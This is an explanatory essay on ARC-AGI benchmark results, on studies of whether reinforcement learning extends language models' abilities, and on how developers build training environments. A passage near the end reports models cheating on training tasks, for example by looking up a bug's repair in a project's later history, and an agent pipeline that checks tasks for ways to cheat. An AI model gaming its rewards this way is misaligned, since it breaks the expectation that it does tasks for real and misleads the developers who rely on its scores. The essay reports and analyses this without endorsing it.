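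ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but usually combined several rules in one puzzle. The average puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. In spring 2025, o3 scored about 3%. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The winning score in the competition, where entries are far smaller systems, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen's system ran without internet access and used open-source AI, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

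The foundation suspects that practice explains part of the rise. A developer can have a model generate and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this until there are millions of puzzles. A new puzzle may then differ little from one the model has practised. In a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC, but in its reasoning the model labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The model had evidently learned about the format, though this does not show that it had seen any of the private puzzles.

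### Different methods with similar scores

A score on these puzzles does not show how a system works. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) presents AlexNot, a system with no neural network that searches for a short program that reproduces a puzzle's examples. Its evolutionary search varies many candidate programs and favours those that are both accurate and simple. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge direct the search towards promising candidates.

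AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger consider this comparable to the third-best private score of 2025, but the public and private sets may differ in difficulty. They also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025 with 24%, and the combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. They conclude that each method can solve puzzles the other misses, and they do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

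Small neural networks can score much higher. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that trained only on ARC data. Training and generating answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The network's score on the public test set is close to o3's first result on private puzzles, but it cannot do other tasks, such as writing an email or fixing a bug. The engineer Mithil Vakde reached 44% for 67 cents with another small network. Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept needed for the public test puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. If so, ARC-AGI-1 mainly tests whether a system can combine known concepts in new ways, which the argument about superintelligence would class as recombination.

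The designers of these specialized systems solved part of each task themselves by choosing how to represent a grid or which patterns to look for. A high score is better evidence of general ability when it comes from a general-purpose model that nobody prepared for the test, but such a score does not show that only large language models can reach it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games made by the foundation's studio. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns. The model is told only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to discover what each control does, what counts as winning and how to win.

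Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine mechanics introduced earlier. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one unlike existing games and unlike the others. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, which would mean the games probably had too much in common.

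The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It uses half of the private games to test commercial models through their developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks, and the other half for the competition. The private games are harder, and most of their mechanics do not appear in the public ones.

Ten members of the public tried each game without training. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person can. The human baseline for each level is a number of actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that at launch this number came from the second-best of the ten players. By April, the foundation was using the upper median of those who completed the level, for example the third-best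 of five.

If the baseline is h actions and the machine takes a actions, its score for the level is

(h/a)².

If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level and the machine needs 20, the machine gets (10/20)², or 25%. At 100 actions the formula would give 1%, but official runs stop at about five times the human number, so the machine would get nothing. The rule limits the extra credit for using fewer actions than the human baseline. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that completed only the first level of one such game out of ten, using as many actions as a person, would score about 0.7% overall.

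The test counts only actions that affect the game. A model may reason between moves for as long as its budget allows, so the test measures how much experience the model needs, not how much computation.

### How GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed

At launch, no leading model scored more than 1%. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% and Opus 4.7 only 0.18%. The analysis covered recordings of 160 games and the models' reasoning during them. The foundation had AI coding agents compare each record with a written strategy for the game, and people then checked the findings.

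The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, the player must turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key pour or dip paint, but it never combined the two actions into a plan.

The models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout, then wasted moves testing ideas that only made sense in Breakout. Here the training data was misleading, not just insufficient, because the game looked like Breakout but had different rules.

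A model could also win a level with a wrong theory of how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough for the mistake not to matter. The next level required pushing objects and matching their shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on one theory and act on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including the right one in some games, but did not commit to any. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special run in which it was prompted to explain itself more fully, so the comparison is less exact than it appears from the scores.

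### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Scores rose quickly that summer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" for a model so good at other work. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. OpenAI then reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol after turning on two settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, one kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarized older parts of the conversation instead of cutting them off.

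In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's next model under two harnesses, the software that passes the game to a model and manages its memory:

- The Standard harness treats models from all companies alike. It discards the model's hidden reasoning after each move and passes on only the notes that the model chose to write in its visible reply. Astra scored 62.7%.
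- The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning and applies compaction. Astra scored 99.9%.

Astra also had six levels of reasoning effort, and with the Provider Adapter it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all of them. On the Standard harness, its score fell from 62.7% at the highest level to 17.5% at the second lowest, then rose to 35.2% with reasoning turned off. The score may have risen because, without hidden reasoning, the model does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

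The best Standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, and the best Provider Adapter run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. The foundation had paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Astra learned the games with little practice. In a run with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that leading models usually played about as efficiently as people once they had worked out the rules. It had expected machines to need many more actions than people even when they won. The human players were untrained members of the public, not skilled puzzle-solvers.

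Astra also kept track of each game in a compact notation it invented for that game. In one game with adjustable coloured parts, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists, in order, changes to the lengths of the parts with colours 8 and 10. Other notes recorded which coordinates operated which control, or the player's position and direction on a given turn. Writing these notes and plans is close to the step that Opus 4.7 missed when it saw paint and a rotating container but made no plan.

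In a separate test, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find paths, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. The human players had no such tools, so this test measures the combined ability of the model and its software.

Later models did slightly better. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small technology site Paktechstan, gives the results the foundation released on 4 December.

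| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard or official harness | With developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | not given |
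| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

### Memory, practice or adaptation

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the 99.9% score to the harness, the software used to run the model. That harness accounts for the 37 points between 99.9% and the 62.7% Astra scored on the Standard harness. It does not explain how Astra reached 62.7%, when the best models had scored below 1% six months earlier with no special software.

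What a harness adds also matters, because some harnesses contain strategies for particular games. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses after studying three of the public games. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it, because the strategy the researchers had built into the harness did not carry over. The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games. It lets the model remember its own reasoning, as the human players could. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had only a notebook would also play worse. Chollet made the same distinction in July, accepting general-purpose settings available to all of a developer's customers but rejecting software made for the benchmark.

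It is harder to tell whether developers trained their models on similar games. The foundation previewed an early version of the games in summer 2025, months before the full release, so developers could have trained any later model on thousands of imitations. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, but it cannot inspect the developers' training data. If a model was trained on imitations, its success would be generalization only in Chollet's system-centric sense, because its developers would have foreseen the type of game.

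There is some evidence of such practice for Opus 5. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as two other models, and that its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games. The evidence covers one model on one benchmark, and nothing comparable is known about Astra.

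Even after heavy practice, a model would still have to discover the rules of each private game, and Astra did so in fewer moves than most people. This is good evidence that it can adapt to unfamiliar tasks, at least within this type of game. It weakens the premise that present methods extrapolate poorly, since general-purpose models almost completely failed at the same games in the spring.

The games are much simpler than the problems a superintelligence would have to solve. ARC Prize notes that their mechanics are deterministic and closed-ended. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a single trial can confirm or refute a guess. Every level has a definite goal, chosen by a designer, that ordinary people can reach in minutes. In research, a result may be due to chance, the goal may be badly chosen, and there may be no solution. ARC Prize calls Astra's result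 meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

### Chollet on language models

Chollet used to be much more dismissive of language models. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called them a dead end for AGI, according to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He also said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by "five to 10 years", because excitement about its models had drawn money away from other approaches.

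The reasoning models of late 2024 changed part of this view. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which names Chollet as the benchmark's designer, still describes base models as limited to memorizing and interpolating. But it credits reasoning models with some "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve problems unlike those one has practised. It says they succeed only where the base model knows the subject well and a verifier can check the answers. The paper expects AI agents to transform most of the economy eventually, but considers machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" well out of reach. ARC Prize (2025) had also written that AGI still needed new ideas.

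According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet also said around the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that any rapid improvement in the scores would represent real progress towards AGI. Such an improvement came within six months. The foundation's report on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, describes the model as a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. By the standard he had set in advance, the result was real progress, and it came from a language model trained to reason, the line of work he had once thought was delaying AGI.

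The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as the application of known ones. That would bring the series closer to the premise that a superintelligence must do things no human has done, but it would also make scoring harder. In the first three versions, the designers knew the solution to every task. A system cannot be the first to have an idea that the designers already know. To test for ideas they do not know, the designers need another way to recognize a good answer, such as a proof checker or a physical measurement.

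## Reinforcement learning on reasoning models: new abilities or better use of old ones

Base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 after reasoning models had mastered it, so the reinforcement learning that turns a base model into a reasoning model makes a large practical difference. If this training creates abilities that the base model lacked, a system could improve through practice beyond what its pretraining data taught it, as Go programs improved through practice from random play. If it only makes the model use its existing abilities more reliably, the model is still limited by what it learned in pretraining.

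### How a model learns from its own successes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common version called GRPO, each round has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of separate solutions to one problem, for example eight. They differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
2. A verifier gives each solution a reward r, which is 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics the verifier compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs a set of tests.
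3. The training program calculates each solution's advantage, (r − m)/s, where m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. (It adds a tiny number to s to avoid dividing by zero.)
4. It adjusts the weights to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If one solution in eight is right, the mean reward m is 0.125 and the standard deviation s is about 0.33. The right solution then has an advantage of about 2.6, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.4. Nobody shows the model a correct solution or grades its intermediate steps, so it can learn only from the solutions it writes.

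If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the weights. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model most needs to learn from these problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will have at least one success in about 8% of groups, so it can still improve slowly. At a success rate of one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 would contain a success. Self-play in Go avoids this difficulty because one side wins every game, however badly both play.

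### What a model can solve in many attempts

To find out whether training has added an ability, researchers compare the trained model with its base model and give both many attempts. They use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for a problem, they collect n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

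where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no correct attempt. With four attempts, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs miss the correct one, so pass@2 is 0.5.

Suppose that a base model solves a problem 1% of the time. Its pass@256 is

1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 0.92.

If a base model can find the answer in 256 attempts about nine times out of ten, training that raises its success rate on a single attempt to 90% may have added no new ability, even though an ordinary test with one attempt will show a large improvement. If the base model's success rate is zero, neither more sampling nor training helps. In practice the rate is never exactly zero, because even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so "cannot solve" means that a model fails within some realistic number of attempts.

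### Base models that overtook their trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for several families of models. For mathematics, they tested LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion on six sets of problems, ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME, a difficult American high-school competition. Each model made up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested models on programming and on mathematical questions about pictures.

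The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The table shows how the smallest Qwen model changed during a single training run on competition problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
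|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Six training algorithms gave similar results, with pass@256 on new problems always within about two points of the base model's. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a trained 7-billion-weight model solved 19 and its base model solved 23, including all of those 19. In one batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20 and the model it started from solved 23, including 19 of those 20.

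Yue and colleagues conclude that the solutions were already present in the base model. Because a model could write an enormous number of texts, they argue, training depends on pretraining to make sensible solutions likely enough to find. An attempt that is very different from what the model usually writes is usually nonsense and gets no reward. Training therefore makes the model's usual approaches more common and others rarer, including some that would have solved other problems. Another 7-billion-weight model, trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every number of attempts, so the size of the network was not the obstacle.

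However, the conclusion that training adds nothing new is too strong for longer tasks. Suppose a task consists of 20 such problems in a row, each depending on the answer to the one before. A trained model with a 90% success rate on each problem will complete the whole task about 12% of the time. For a base model with a 1% success rate on each, the probability is 1 in 10^40, so no realistic number of attempts would be enough unless a verifier could check each step separately. By the pass@k test, the trained model would have an ability that the base model lacked, even though training had only made it more reliable at each step.

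### Lucky answers and short training runs

Another objection is that pass@k counts right answers reached by bad reasoning. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a pass@1024 of about 64%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed counting an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct.

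They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning that Yue and colleagues had also tested. When they graded only the final answers, the base model again caught up. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 competition came after the base model's training cutoff, which rules out memorization of those problems.

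The grader was a model with only 8 billion weights, although Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and reviewed some of its hardest decisions by hand. The advantage was much less apparent on easier problem sets and absent on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the model was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes physics problems and free-form answers.

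Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to some of the hardest problems themselves. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25 school arithmetic problems they checked. Excluding one ambiguous case, it also had one for five of the six AIME problems.

But such judgements depend on how strict the reader is. One of the two base-model solutions printed as examples of correct reasoning contains two mistakes that cancel out. The problem involves adding 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 2,024, then subtracting 905. The model instead subtracts 805 from 1,924. Both numbers are 100 too low, so it still gets the right difference, 1,119, and the right final answer. The method is sound, but a strict grader would have rejected the solution.

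The evidence from programming is mixed. The base models caught up there too, and lucky answers cannot explain this because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. But Wen and colleagues cite another team's trained model, AceReason-Nemotron, that kept its lead on a newer programming test.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β. If p is the share of solutions with sound reasoning and s is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantage of a soundly reasoned solution is

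(1 − p)(α − β)/s.

A sound solution has a positive average advantage, so training makes sound reasoning more common. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the average advantage is about 1.5 for a sound solution and about −0.4 for an unsound one. The argument fails for problems on which a faulty shortcut often gives the right answer. After 180 steps of the paper's own training run, nearly all answers to many of the easier problems were right, but a substantial share of the reasoning was still flawed.

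ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, gave a different reply. Liu's team suspected that other researchers had trained their models on only one subject and stopped before the models had really begun to explore. As Wen and colleagues summarize it, the team found new patterns of reasoning after longer training, but also some loss in pass@k. The run in the table lasted longer than many and its pass@256 kept falling, but it covered only mathematics, so it does not rule out this explanation.

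Cai and colleagues tried to solve the problem of missing rewards directly. In each of three rounds, they had the model attempt each problem 256 times to find problems just within or just beyond its reach. They gave the model a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

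Before training, the five models failed on a combined 538 test problems. After training, they solved 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 others that they could solve before. The experiment shows that a little outside help can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but it does not separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from the effect of choosing suitable problems. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. A model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 15% of a standard set of mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 50% for an older model without that training. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected format or length.

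### Combining skills the model already has

A model that can do two operations separately may still be unable to do one after the other, much as Zhao and colleagues' small models failed on new pairings of familiar operations. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that language models can learn to combine operations this way through reinforcement learning, and they count this as a new skill. Their task has 24 basic operations on strings of characters, according to *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses it. For example, if one operation doubled every letter and another reversed the string, applying them in that order to "abc" would give "ccbbaa". Nesting more operations makes the task harder.

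*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used pass@k to test whether such combinations are new. When a model had learned the basic skills well beforehand, reinforcement learning gave it a lead over its earlier version that lasted up to 512 attempts. If training had only made existing solutions more likely, the earlier version should have caught up with more attempts. When the model had instead memorized combined problems without learning the separate skills well, the earlier version caught up by 32 attempts.

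Reinforcement learning does not always teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each part needs the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts. Without such examples it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. This may be because a model that hasn't learned to pass results from one part to the next almost never completes a chain, so it gets no reward to learn from. The paper notes that the lack of improvement conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

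Skill at short chains of problems can carry over to slightly longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of math problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Compared with training only on the original problems, training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. But *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on separate skills transfers only weakly to tasks that combine them, while practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

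The structure of a combination matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 10, both of these work:

- (2 + 3) × (7 − 5)
- 2 × (3 + (7 − 5))

The first expression splits the work into two small, equal parts, while the second nests each step inside the next. Models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers than they had trained with and produced expressions with shapes they had not seen. They learned the balanced shapes first and remained unreliable at right-nested expressions like the second.

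Two studies tested models on problems further from their training data. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both. Their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had models write programs that simulate moving objects. The models passed every test on 60 to 70% of problems that combined familiar features in new ways, such as a moving box with gravity. They scored near zero on new kinds of motion, such as a perfectly repeating path. The paper suggests that combinations are easier in programming because a model can merge two existing pieces of code, while a mathematical combination may require a new reasoning step.

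### Why easy problems help with hard ones

These conflicting results leave open what a model must have learned before reinforcement learning begins, and which problems it should then be trained on. These questions are hard to answer by studying public models, because their training data are secret. In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue published a study of how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact, using artificial reasoning problems that let them control both stages. The study emphasized that training should take place at the edge of a model's competence, on problems that are hard but still within reach. Cai and colleagues connect their own method with this condition.

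*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a very simple model. The input lists, in any order, which point follows which in two separate chains of points. The model is given a starting point and must name the last point of that chain. It may write down intermediate points, but the reward depends only on the final answer.

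If enough of the training problems start near the end of a chain, the model provably learns to follow the chain one point at a time, and this method then works from any starting point. The training time grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. If every training problem starts far from the end, the model barely changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

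A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model takes each step correctly with probability 0.8, and after any mistake is equally likely to end on either chain. When the answer is two steps away, the model is right 82% of the time, and improving each step to 0.9 would raise this to about 90%. When the answer is 50 steps away, it is right 50.0% of the time, and the same improvement would raise this only to 50.3%. Because the end of either chain is a plausible answer, the model still gets plenty of rewards on long problems, but those rewards barely depend on whether its steps are correct. Easy problems give a clear signal, and the skill learned from them also works on hard ones.

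The proof covers a network with a single simplified layer that already has a slight preference for moving forward along the chain, so Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained a general language model with 3 billion weights on systems of arithmetic equations at different levels of complexity. After training only on level 15, the model solved 53% of new problems at that level. It solved 96% after training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15, and 92% after training on levels 1 to 10, with no practice at level 15. Training only on very easy problems did not work. The mixtures that worked included some problems easy enough to provide clear feedback and others hard enough to resemble the test.

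A model that succeeds on easier problems may not use the same method on harder ones. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model the code of a function and asked for several inputs that would produce a given output. Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 3142. The model can work backwards to find that the 3 came from a 3 or an 8, the 1 from a 1 or a 6, and so on, which gives 16 valid inputs. If it guesses whole inputs, it has 10,000 to try.

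Reinforcement learning taught the model to work backwards. On new functions of the same kind as those in training, it scored about 90% and worked backwards 85% of the time. On harder problems, it often went back to guessing until it ran out of tokens. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the task only required more answers, but fell to 6% for functions whose inputs and outputs had different lengths. The model had evidently learned a good method but did not use it reliably outside familiar conditions.

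Pang and Wang found an indirect remedy. They gave half of the training problems only one valid input, which makes guessing especially wasteful. The model's performance hardly changed on the original type of problem, but on harder variants it worked backwards nearly twice as often and became much more accurate. Raising the share to three quarters made it work backwards even more often but lowered its accuracy, partly because it had less practice finding several answers. So what a model learns from a problem depends on which methods work well on it, as well as on how difficult or unfamiliar it is.

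### How far repeated small steps could lead

Most of the gains in these experiments were on problems close to what the models could already solve. Training made rare successes common or extended known skills to somewhat longer or newly combined problems. It achieved almost nothing on problems that needed a new kind of solution. But the range of problems a model can learn from can grow during training. Once a model reliably solves problems at the edge of its ability, it begins to solve slightly harder ones occasionally, and it can learn from those successes. If each round of training increased the length of the chains a model could solve by half, ten rounds would take it from chains of 10 steps to chains of more than 570.

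None of these studies showed progress on that scale. Cai and colleagues completed three rounds, each using a teacher's solutions. Continuing for much longer would require new problems with checkable answers at every level of difficulty. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found could also accumulate, with early rounds making an approach rarer before the model needs it in a later round.

The most serious difficulty is that a longer chain of familiar steps still contains only familiar steps. A model could reach a new method gradually if it were rewarded for part of that method on easier problems. This is possible in Go because slightly better play wins slightly more often. Nobody knows whether a major scientific idea can also be reached in small steps, through a series of problems whose answers a program can check. If it can, the system never has to make a large leap, so premise 3 of the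 argument is false for that idea. Otherwise, this kind of practice will stop short of it.

The experiments on language models described here used networks with about 3 to 32 billion weights, and most trained them on a single type of problem. The leading companies train much larger models on a wider range of tasks, and they do not release the corresponding base models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggests that training on that scale may improve a model more than these experiments indicate. But it is unclear how much of that success came from reinforcement learning, since the model's size, its pretraining data and any practice on similar games may also have contributed.

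## Widening the training distribution instead of extrapolating from it

If a developer trained a model on a wide enough range of tasks, almost every task that matters would resemble one the model had practised, and it would seldom have to extrapolate. This is the objection to premise 2 of the argument. The leading companies have taken this approach for years, first by expanding the pretraining text and more recently by building practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

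### From more text to more tasks

Before 2020, developers usually pretrained a language model on general text and then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task. OpenAI's GPT-3 made many of those copies unnecessary. If a user wrote a prompt with three English words and their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, the model would translate the fourth without any change to its weights. This "few-shot" learning often beat carefully fine-tuned models, according to *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025).

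Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to complete such lists. But web text contains glossaries, quizzes and many other lists of pairs, so GPT-3's success could reflect wide coverage in its training data as well as generalization. A larger corpus widens coverage mainly by including more rare material. A kind of document that accounts for one token in 10 billion would supply 30 of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, and 4,500 of the 45 trillion on which the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

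Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil work at Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks and says it sells them to the leading AI laboratories. In June 2025 they argued that reinforcement learning was still where language modelling had been before GPT-3, because developers trained models on narrow sets of tasks and the resulting skills broke down on others. They expected training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

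Barnett and colleagues also estimated how much practice this would take. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, or about six years of human work at five minutes per problem. Increasing the computation a thousandfold, to the level of a leading pretraining run, would require about 6,000 years of tasks if the training recipe stayed the same. They consider 10,000 years the right order of magnitude, comparable to the effort behind Windows Server 2008.

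They proposed creating tasks from existing software. The model receives a detailed specification of a program and must write one that behaves identically, so the original program provides the right output for any input. They admitted that thorough tests would still take a lot of engineering. They also doubted that this method would fully automate labour, since a model that copies well-specified software may still be poor at management and open-ended planning.

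### How developers build an environment

An environment is a setting in which a model can act, such as a simulated website, and each task in it has a prompt and an automatic grader. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI. In one example, the model uses a copy of Airbnb's website to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates. In another, it makes a table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel. The first environments were for mathematics and programming, and the use of environments for office work is now growing fast.

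At Mechanize, one engineer typically spends about a week on a task. A page for job applicants, in which Mechanize describes the work, divides it into four stages:

1. The engineer finds something that leading coding agents do badly and designs a task around it.
2. The engineer writes a grader, which combines ordinary software tests with a list of criteria for a language model to apply.
3. The engineer repeatedly checks the grader for unfair, incomplete or inconsistent scoring. This usually takes the longest.
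4. The engineer studies many failed attempts to make sure that the model, and not the task, was at fault.

A failure is useful when, for example, the model hardcodes text in an application that supports several languages, but not when it loses points for failing to guess a parameter name that wasn't in the instructions.

Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about cheating. In a bug-fixing task, for example, a model may look up the repair in the project's later history. Several also wanted models to succeed in at least 2 or 3% of attempts, so that they have some successes to learn from. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, while a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would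 buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

Mechanize predicts in *How to fully automate software engineering* that a shortage of realistic environments will soon severely limit reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain also call creating these environments a key bottleneck, though many of their interviewees sell environments.

Automation could ease the shortage. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tried to have leading models build environments, but found it hard to maintain quality without human help. By September 2026, DeepSeek had reported a largely automatic process. One AI agent picks a software project, confirms that it can run and be tested, and proposes changes to it. Another sets up an isolated copy with tests and removes clues to the solution. Several more agents attempt the task, an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes what the inspector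 finds.

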